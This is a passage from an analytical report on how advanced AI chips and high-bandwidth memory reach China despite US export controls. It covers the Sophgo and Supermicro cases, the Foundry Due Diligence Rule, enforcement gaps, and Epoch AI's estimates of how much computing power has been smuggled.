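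Sophgo may not have been Huawei's only front. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed TSMC was still making networking chips and a 5-nanometre server processor for Huawei through shell companies. Their belief is much weaker evidence than a TSMC die found inside a Huawei product. Neither part is an AI chip, but if they are right, the arrangement leaves SMIC more capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, because SMIC would otherwise have to make these parts on the same lines.

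### How the Foundry Due Diligence Rule works

BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which puts the burden of proof on the foundry and its customer. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, explains how it works. In its original form the rule had four main steps:

1. BIS presumes that any logic die made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer is a restricted AI chip, whatever the customer calls it. The foundry needs a licence to export the die unless someone BIS trusts shows that the presumption is wrong.
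2. A designer that BIS has vetted and put on its approved list can vouch for its own chip. So can an "authorised" designer, which has to be located in Taiwan or a close American ally and cannot have its headquarters in China. Authorised designers had until 13 April 2026 before they had to apply for full approval.
3. Other designers can rely on a transistor count. Either the foundry packages the chip itself, or it sends the die to a packaging company that BIS has approved, and whoever does the packaging attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises in later years to as much as 40 billion.
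4. The foundry completes a vetting form on each designer and reports to BIS.

The transistor count is a sensible test because it's hard to fake. A customer can misstate how fast a chip will be, but the foundry can estimate the number of transistors from the die's area and the density of the process, and it knows both. Nvidia's A100 has about 65 million transistors per square millimetre on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. At that density, the die that Sophgo ordered would have about 43 billion. A single die would have failed the test, and a 910C, which contains two, would have failed by a wide margin.

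Chinese designers cannot become approved or authorised, and no Chinese packaging company had approval when CSIS described the rule. A company like Sophgo could therefore still get advanced chips from TSMC, but only small ones that an approved packager outside China had checked. The House committee regards this as a fundamental flaw and wants BIS to abolish the exceptions. It argues that a designer can stay just under the transistor limit, leave out high-bandwidth memory and still design a chip that exceeds the American performance threshold.

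Another weakness, according to CSIS, is that an approved designer might be tempted by the money to order dies on Huawei's behalf. The transistor count would not catch this, because approved designers do not have to rely on it.

### Why the rule's force was in doubt

The Foundry Rule presumed that advanced dies were AI chips, which brought them under the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published a day earlier. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The presumption remained, but a foundry could now argue that a die presumed to be an AI chip no longer needed a licence to go to, say, Singapore.

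The gap did not cover openly Chinese buyers, who still needed a licence under the 2023 rule on companies headquartered in China. But a front company registered elsewhere, the obvious successor to Sophgo, could have used it if the foundry did not know about the company's Chinese owner.

The department added to the confusion by announcing its decision in a press release while leaving the regulation on the books. Companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the press release counted as a rule.

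On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned exporters not to treat the non-enforcement policy as a blanket safe harbour. BIS's reasoning did not resolve the question for the Foundry Rule, however, and arguably made the problem worse, because the worldwide requirement behind that rule was no older than the AI Diffusion Rule.

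On 6 August 2026 the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked BIS to settle the matter. His letter proposed that BIS either publish guidance confirming that foundries still needed licences worldwide, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate requirement for foundries and packagers. He also asked for a briefing by the end of August on whether BIS had found any chips diverted because of the ambiguity. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the Foundry Rule, so the ambiguity may have done little harm.

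The Bureau of Industry and Security in effect responded in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and leaves foundries and packagers with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster explains that the change affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Within a day of the rule taking effect, The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that TSMC would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained American licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The report implies that TSMC had been doing a fair amount of advanced work for Chinese customers under the old exceptions.

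The new rule may not create the worldwide requirement Moolenaar asked for. BIS says the tightening applies to designers in places that already face a licence requirement for advanced chips, which now include Malaysia and Singapore. A front company in a country without that requirement might still find it easier to get chips made. Foundries must investigate whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, so a lot depends on how well they can find hidden owners.

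### How China stockpiled memory

The United States announced its control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Bloomberg had reported the plan in August, so Chinese buyers had months of warning. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. The timing matches the jump in unexplained HBM in the last quarter of 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts at about 38% of the world's supply.

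Most of Samsung's sales were probably legal at the time, but supplying Huawei was not, and Patel and colleagues say that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to it. Better tracking would have recorded this trade but not stopped it, whereas a control that took effect the day it was announced would have stopped more than half of it.

Huawei's stockpile of memory closely matched its stockpile of TSMC dies. Each 910C needs two dies and eight memory stacks, so Huawei could have made 1.45 million of them from its 2.9 million dies, using 11.6 million stacks. After packaging losses, Huawei could build more than a million AI chips from the two stockpiles without any Chinese-made dies or memory.

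### How memory got through after the control

One reported route took advantage of how the United States had written the control. It covered HBM sold by itself but not HBM inside a chip that was too slow to need a licence. Patel, Nishball and Xie describe a chain of companies that they say used this exemption:

1. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, sold the memory to Faraday, a company that helps others design chips.
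2. SPIL, a packaging company, attached the memory to a cheap 16-nanometre logic die.
3. Faraday shipped the packages to China, where the buyers melted the solder and removed the memory.

Patel and colleagues think the packages had unusually weak solder that melted at a low temperature to make removal easy. CoAsia's revenue rose sharply soon after the control took effect. A transistor count would not have flagged the shipment, because the logic die was small and harmless and the valuable part was the memory.

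Sources disagree about whether this trade has ended. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed it had stopped after they exposed it, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal, though they thought other routes might exist. Epoch AI bases its estimate of 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with memory smuggled in 2026 on unusually high revenue at CoAsia and Faraday. At 96 gigabytes per chip and Epoch AI's assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, that memory is worth only about $115 million. Ordinary changes in sales could easily account for that much revenue, so the estimate is weak evidence that the smuggling continues.

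### China's own memory

CXMT, China's main HBM producer, is trying to replace foreign supply. In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's H200. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, a trial stage before volume manufacturing, and says mass production could begin in 2027. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported that by late October CXMT was planning to go ahead with production even though only 20 to 30% of its output worked.

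Modest improvements in individual layers could raise this low yield a lot, because faults add up in a stack. If a stack has eight layers and one bad layer ruins it, a yield of 20 to 30% means 82 to 86% of the layers are good. Raising that share to 95% would increase the yield to 66%. CXMT could therefore double its output of working stacks fairly quickly without new factories, and outsiders counting its machines would see no change.

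CXMT also has plenty of ordinary memory production that it could convert to HBM. Patel and colleagues put its total capacity at about 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis's figures, expects its HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. But conversion is expensive. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) estimates that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, some of which rose in price by more than 600% in 2025. A purely commercial company might prefer to sell ordinary memory, but the Chinese government has invested $2 billion in CXMT through a state fund and may have priorities other than profit.

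### Why memory limits China more than dies do

When Huawei lost access to TSMC, SMIC could make replacement dies, though with a poor yield. Chinese memory makers could not come close to replacing the number of stacks Samsung had supplied. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the dies China could produce, but at most 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. The 5 million figure is doubtful because it assumes that all of China's most advanced logic capacity goes to AI chips, but even if it were several times too high, memory would still be the tighter limit.

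The Chinese government seems to agree. According to Patel and colleagues, its negotiators asked the United States in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. Negotiators don't always ask for what they need most, but this request is good evidence because China weakened its position by revealing to Washington which control was hurting.

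The limit that memory places on China's chip output should loosen. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese producers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM, loosens the limit further. Controls on memory will therefore probably hold back China's output most over the next year or two.

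### Packaging as a checkpoint

Dies and memory come together at packaging, so a packager knows how many of each it received and how many finished chips it shipped. An inspector there can count AI chips directly, without estimating the foundry's yield. TSMC could supply most of the numbers for chips from American designers. Nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS packaging, according to CNAS, and TSMC controls almost all of the capacity for it.

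Inspectors would still have to examine failed packages or watch their destruction. At the 75% survival rate that CSIS reported for the 910C, a packager that received parts for a million chips would write off 250,000. If it declared 300,000 failures and sold the 50,000 that worked, its totals would balance.

A more serious weakness is that TSMC is not the only company that can do this work. Independent packagers such as ASE, SPIL and Amkor operate outside China, and JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are large Chinese ones. Epoch AI calls packaging a relative strength for China, because foreign chip companies have outsourced it there for decades. JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack memory dies from CXMT, whereas Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron stack their own. An inspector counting Chinese HBM would therefore have to visit the packagers as well as CXMT.

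American export records are less helpful for packaging than for lithography. Hybrid bonding is a newer method that joins dies directly by their copper contacts, and Epoch AI finds that most of the tools used for the bonding itself need no licence. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Figures like these show governments that China is expanding, but not which factories have the tools or what those factories package.

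In the Sophgo case, the dies left TSMC unpackaged, so a checkpoint at TSMC's own packaging lines would have missed the Ascends. This is why the Foundry Rule sent unvetted designers to approved packagers. A designer cannot quietly pass a die to Huawei if it has to go to an approved packager first. CSIS reports that TSMC went further and stopped shipping dies to packaging sites in China, even those run by approved companies. This protects TSMC's dies but does not affect SMIC's, which can go to a Chinese packager without leaving the country.

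### Which records would catch another Sophgo

A foundry's records alone would show that Sophgo had ordered wafers, paid for them and received them. The fraud becomes visible only when somebody compares the foundry's shipments with what happened next. For each customer and each design, the numbers should balance:

Dies shipped = dies in finished chips + dies in failed packages + dies in storage

Suppose TSMC shipped the 2.9 million dies evenly over 20 months, or 145,000 a month. A die normally enters packaging within weeks of leaving the foundry. After six months Sophgo would have received 870,000 dies, and an auditor would have found few or no packages to match. Sophgo could have claimed that the dies were in storage, but the auditor could have checked that by visiting the warehouse. If TSMC had then stopped shipping, Huawei would not have received the remaining dies, about 2 million.

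The auditor would need several other records to make this work:

- from the foundry, the number of working dies as well as wafers, because a customer could otherwise blame missing dies on a bad yield
- from the memory makers, the serial numbers of HBM stacks and the name of the company that will use them, since a distributor's name reveals little
- from the packagers, the dies and stacks they received, the chips they finished and the ones they scrapped
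- from the designer, its sales of finished products, because an order worth $500 million should lead to a product that somebody can buy

Comparing layouts would be a cheap extra check. TSMC has the layout of every die it prints, and firms such as TechInsights photograph the dies inside products on the market. Routinely comparing TSMC's layouts with photographs of new Huawei chips could have identified the customer as soon as one of those chips reached a laboratory. However, the check would always come late, because the chip has to be on sale first.

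The memory that reportedly went through Faraday would pass most of these checks. Samsung's records of the stacks would match the packager's, and the finished packages would match the shipments to China. To catch it, an auditor would have to ask why anyone would attach expensive memory to a cheap 16-nanometre die, and then find out whether the buyer was using the chip or taking it apart.

No single government can demand all these records. BIS can require reports from TSMC because TSMC uses American technology, but it would need South Korea's help to follow Samsung's memory through distributors, and Taiwan's to inspect SPIL. The companies would also have to reveal yields and customer orders that they normally keep from one another, so they would probably accept only an auditor that none of their competitors could influence. Once a die or memory stack reaches a packager in China, an auditor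 can tell from the foreign records that it is missing, but not what happened to it.

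## How finished chips are smuggled, and how many

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand advanced Nvidia chips into China by the end of 2025, but the high end of the best public estimate is more than five times the low end. Most of the uncertainty is about smuggling that no journalist or investigator has found. Two alleged schemes account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the known cases. One involves servers made by Supermicro, an American manufacturer, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

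### Where sellers lose sight of the buyer

A chip can change hands several times between Nvidia and a data centre, and each seller usually knows little beyond the next company in the chain:

| Seller | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Which server maker, distributor or cloud provider bought the chips | Who buys the servers that other companies build |
| Server maker | Who ordered the servers and where it delivered them | Whether the buyer keeps them there |
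| Distributor or reseller | Which company paid | Who owns that company, or whether it is buying for someone else |
| Cloud provider | Which servers it owns and who pays to use them | Who is behind a customer's account |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that diversion happens after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer manufacturers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). When a senator asked about companies that rent out Nvidia hardware, Huang said it was hard to know who the final users were because "they're not my customers".

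CNAS expects smugglers to use two main methods. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in several countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company outside China, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers or Nvidia, and send some on. The second method is probably harder to detect, because the company has a genuine reason to order thousands of chips and a data centre to show visitors.

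Simple tricks are often enough to smuggle chips. Sellers told reporters that they had labelled shipments as tea or toys. Once the chips are in China, brokers can sell them fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and several could be advertising the same servers.

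### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send Supermicro's servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name Supermicro, but Singh, Freifeld and Nellis identified it in a Reuters report. The company is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators.

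The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1.
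3. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.
4. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents to convince Supermicro's compliance staff that Company-1 was the final user.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, which news reports often give as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that most of the servers went to China, but they put a firm figure on only part of the total. They allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. That would be roughly 16,000 chips in about three weeks, at the average price of about $31,000 per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures for the case.

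The defendants allegedly hid the missing servers by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Supermicro's auditors saw some of them in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million of shipments. The group later prepared some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas and their boxes.

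An inspector who counted boxes and read serial numbers could have missed the fraud. Switching on a random sample of servers would have exposed it, but a rented warehouse may not have the power, cooling or trained staff needed to run them.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027, but the only source for this is Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

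On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group diverted servers partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly placed orders through companies he owned to hide who the servers were for. The Justice Department says one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Supermicro responded that it no longer had any connection with the accused and had long ago barred dealings with Megaspeed, according to DIGITIMES's *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026).

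Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China. The charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao remain unproven.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, the company imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 AI chips. Nvidia catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites that held about 86,000 chips. Both chip counts come from Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes.

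The difference of 50,000 chips does not prove that any went to China. Some could have been in storage, on their way to a data centre, at sites that Nvidia had not visited, or with a legitimate buyer elsewhere. But the chips are expensive and lose value quickly, so a company would need a good reason to leave thousands of them idle. Megaspeed should also be able to show where they are.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, traced Megaspeed's ownership and found several ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Such ties would matter even if every chip had stayed in Southeast Asia, because of the licence rule for companies with Chinese parents.

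American officials have been looking into Megaspeed since 2024. According to a joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, and American and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

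A week before the statement, the *New York Times* reported that Commerce's investigation had stopped suddenly after Nvidia intervened, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The departments complained of inaccurate public reporting and said the case had moved from one department to the other. That could explain why Commerce's investigators stopped work, but not why so little happened in public for the next 17 months. Megaspeed is not a defendant in the December indictment.

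### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025 in which chips had left legitimate supply chains, and left out attempts that it knew had failed. Its list has twelve cases:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
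| Seven smaller cases | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |
| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the computing power, so the total depends heavily on one case that has not yet gone to trial and another in which the chips may not have been smuggled. Without Megaspeed, the total falls to 171,000 H100-equivalents.

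The new charges make it more likely that Megaspeed was involved in smuggling, but they also raise the possibility that the two rows count some of the same chips. When Epoch AI made its list in April 2026, Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be separate companies with different suppliers. The overlap may well be small. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the Shao case involves more than 1,000 servers, and at eight chips each, 1,000 servers would hold only about 5% of the chips on the list.

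### How the detection rate drives the answer

Epoch AI uses two models to estimate the total, including smuggling that nobody has reported. The diversion model starts from the known cases, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and divides by the detection rate, which is the share of smuggling that has come to light:

Total smuggled = known allegations × share that is true ÷ detection rate

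Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% and a range of 10 to 80%, although a note to the same analysis gives the upper end as 60%. It based the 25% partly on estimated detection rates for other financial crimes, which are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

Dividing all 282,000 H100-equivalents by 25% gives 1.1 million, about twice the diversion model's median of 530,000. The median is lower mainly because Epoch AI discounts the reported figures. It assumes that about 80% of what the sources report is accurate, counts only $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers as diverted, and allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing.

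A rough version of these discounts is to count three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the others, then take 20% off. That leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents, and the detection rate does the rest:

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the rough discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
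| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column runs from 190,000 to 1.5 million, nearly the same as the diversion model's published range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. A single assumption could therefore account for almost all of the model's uncertainty.

The 25% figure may be too low. A server smuggled to China is missing from where its owner says it is, whereas tax evasion usually involves no missing object. Epoch AI also points out that catching a smuggler often reveals years of earlier shipments. Large schemes leave more evidence than small ones, so investigators may have found most of the smuggled chips even if they have found only a few of the smugglers.

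The Supermicro scheme allegedly moved billions of dollars' worth of servers before the public learned of it. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on shipments to Company-1 and the public indictment. Other cases from 2024 and 2025 may still be under investigation. If so, the detection rate for those years will rise as those cases become public, even if no new shipments are caught.

### Estimating from the market inside China

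Epoch AI's resale model estimates smuggling from what journalists have learned from sellers in China. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 vendors and that a typical one sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that around 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors and that buyers arrange the rest themselves.

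The midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, which gives 120,000 chips a year. The allowance for other routes raises that to about 146,000. The model's average is higher because a few very large sellers can sell more than dozens of small ones combined. The *Financial Times* found one such seller, Gate of the Era, which had reportedly sold almost $400 million of servers during the three months in 2025 when Washington blocked Nvidia's H20.

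The resale model gives an estimate of 700,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines it with the diversion model, giving diversion more weight, for a final estimate of 660,000 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The final estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the 90% range, smuggling would have supplied more than half of China's total.

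The final range is narrower than it should be. Epoch AI draws a random result from each model and averages the two, so a high draw from one often cancels a low draw from the other. This method assumes that the models' errors are unrelated, but both models depend on investigative journalism, and five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the evidence on resale. If reporters have missed a whole type of smuggler, both estimates will be too low.

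The two medians are close, which is still useful. The diversion model would give a total of several million chips only if the detection rate were well below 10%, and the resale model would do so only if there were far more vendors than reporters have found, or much larger ones.

### Why chip counts and computing power differ

CNAS made an earlier estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and Epoch AI says the range was 20,000 to 800,000. It is easy to mistake this for a much lower figure than Epoch AI's 660,000, but the two numbers cover different periods and use different units. Epoch AI also published a like-for-like comparison, in which ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 builds on the CNAS figure for 2024:

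| | CNAS, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 | ChinaTalk, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 169,000 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 159,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 is 24% higher than CNAS's, but its estimate of their total computing power is 54% higher because it assumed fewer A100s and more H100s and H200s. CNAS assumed that about a third of the smuggled chips were A100s, an older model with roughly 30% of an H100's computing power.

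In 2025, smuggled computing power grew faster than the number of smuggled chips, as smugglers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their computing power tripled. Its figures for the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases imply that a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. A customs service that measures its success by the number of chips it stops could therefore underestimate how fast smuggling is growing.

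Epoch AI adapted its resale model from CNAS's work, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's total, so the three estimates are not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

CNAS also estimated that smuggled chips made up a smaller share of China's supply, at about 10% of the computing power the country acquired for training in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40%. Epoch AI's figure of a third covers all the computing power China had accumulated by the end of 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from changes in 2025, when the H20 ban cut off a large legal supply and gave buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

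### What procurement and trade records show

C4ADS searched Chinese government procurement documents and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often a small part of a contract worth millions of dollars, and the suppliers were companies without recognised credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

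C4ADS identified 50 shipments in the trade data, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one server with eight chips. At the universities' average of about $30,000 per chip, the shipments would contain fewer than 450 chips in total.

These totals are hundreds of times smaller than Epoch AI's, but the findings do not conflict. C4ADS counted only chips named in a document or customs record, and its procurement records covered about six months. Its data leave out chips declared to customs as something else, such as toys, and purchases by private Chinese AI companies, which do not publish them as public universities do. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

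Its work is more useful for identifying buyers than for counting chips. Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, far too few to train a leading AI model but enough to run one or to do a good deal of military research. Export controls can leave China's largest AI companies short of chips without stopping a weapons laboratory from getting the few dozen it needs.

### Who enforces the rules

BIS had a total budget of $191 million in June 2025, according to CNAS. The White House had asked Congress to raise it by 64%, to $313 million, for the following year. Company-1 alone allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers, 13 times BIS's annual budget. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so those servers could have sold for at least $1.25 billion more than they cost.

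More money would probably help most with investigations, which take a long time. Between the start of the second Trump administration and November 2026, American prosecutors charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which three people allegedly planned to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and ship them to China through Thailand. The maximum sentence for conspiring to violate the main export control law is 20 years, so a conviction can be a serious deterrent if smugglers expect to be caught.

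BIS also does end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be. These checks need the host country's permission, and the buyer usually gets some warning. In the Supermicro case, the warning allegedly gave Sun time to prepare the replicas. A visit also shows only where the servers are that day. Nvidia had a similar problem with a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI still counts its 2,400 chips as smuggled.

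The United States relies heavily on governments in the countries that the chips pass through:

- Singapore arrested three men in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million, and prosecutors charged them with fraud. The Aperia and Li Ming cases on Epoch AI's list add up to the same amount and are probably the same servers. Singaporean police also took part in the visit to Megaspeed.
- Malaysia announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips would need a permit.
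- Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list in June 2025. That does little about servers with false paperwork, such as those that allegedly passed through Supermicro's Taiwanese facilities on their way to Company-1.

Singapore's fraud charges show how a country can act without an export control like America's. Prosecutors there could argue that the men had lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. A fraud charge works only if the supplier was deceived, so it would not cover a sale in which everybody knew the destination.

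The November 2026 rule that requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia should make schemes like these harder, because BIS can now examine many more orders before the chips leave. But BIS also has many more applications to read, and a false end-user statement could fool a licensing officer as easily as one allegedly fooled Supermicro's compliance staff.

### What Nvidia has said about smuggling

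In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Singapore had charged the three men that February, in a case that news reports linked to Nvidia's chips. The $510 million of Supermicro servers was allegedly being shipped to China in the weeks around his remark, though nothing published so far shows that Huang knew about the shipments.

Huang took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, telling senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also mentioned Nvidia's new software for checking where its chips are, but told the committee that some customers and countries might not accept it.

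In defence of Nvidia itself, Huang said he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them. That could be true even if a customer sent every chip to China, because it is only a claim about what Nvidia believed at the time.

Jensen Huang also expressed "great confidence" in Nvidia's own customers and said he did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Megaspeed is the hardest case for his argument that diversion happens further down the chain, because it bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. His opinion of the company also carries less weight because he testified that he had an affair with Alice Huang from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026.

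Huang answered that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement body had asked him to hand over records. That is hard to reconcile with the government's account, because Commerce says it asked Nvidia for records about Megaspeed in May 2025. Huang may not have known about the request, or may have thought the question was about him personally.

At the start of the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

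### What would narrow the estimates

Shipping records and testimony at Liaw's trial might show whether $1.25 billion or $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China in the largest known case, a difference of about 70,000 H100-equivalents. With Epoch AI's 25% detection rate and 20% discount for accuracy, that difference alone would change the diversion model's total by roughly 225,000 H100-equivalents.

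Megaspeed's chips should be easier to trace, because Nvidia and the server makers know the serial numbers of what they sold. Investigators could compare those numbers with the equipment in Megaspeed's data centres and ask the company to account for any chips that are missing. They would need to check the chips themselves, not just the stickers on the servers.

Measuring the detection rate directly would provide the most valuable evidence. Suppose American investigators bought 200 smuggled chips from many different sellers in China, and Nvidia traced each one to its original buyer. If 50 came from buyers in the known cases, the detection rate would be about 25%, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. Dividing the rough figure of 150,000 H100-equivalents by that rate would give a total of about 480,000 to 790,000, compared with the current estimate of 190,000 to 1.5 million.

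The sample would be biased. Investigators would miss companies that arrange their own smuggling, since those companies have no reason to sell the chips, and some brokers might refuse to deal with an unfamiliar buyer. It would still be better than an assumption borrowed from tax evasion. It would also identify the distributors and cloud companies whose chips kept turning up in China, and BIS could use that information even if the total remained uncertain.

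## Lawful routes that put computing power out of sight

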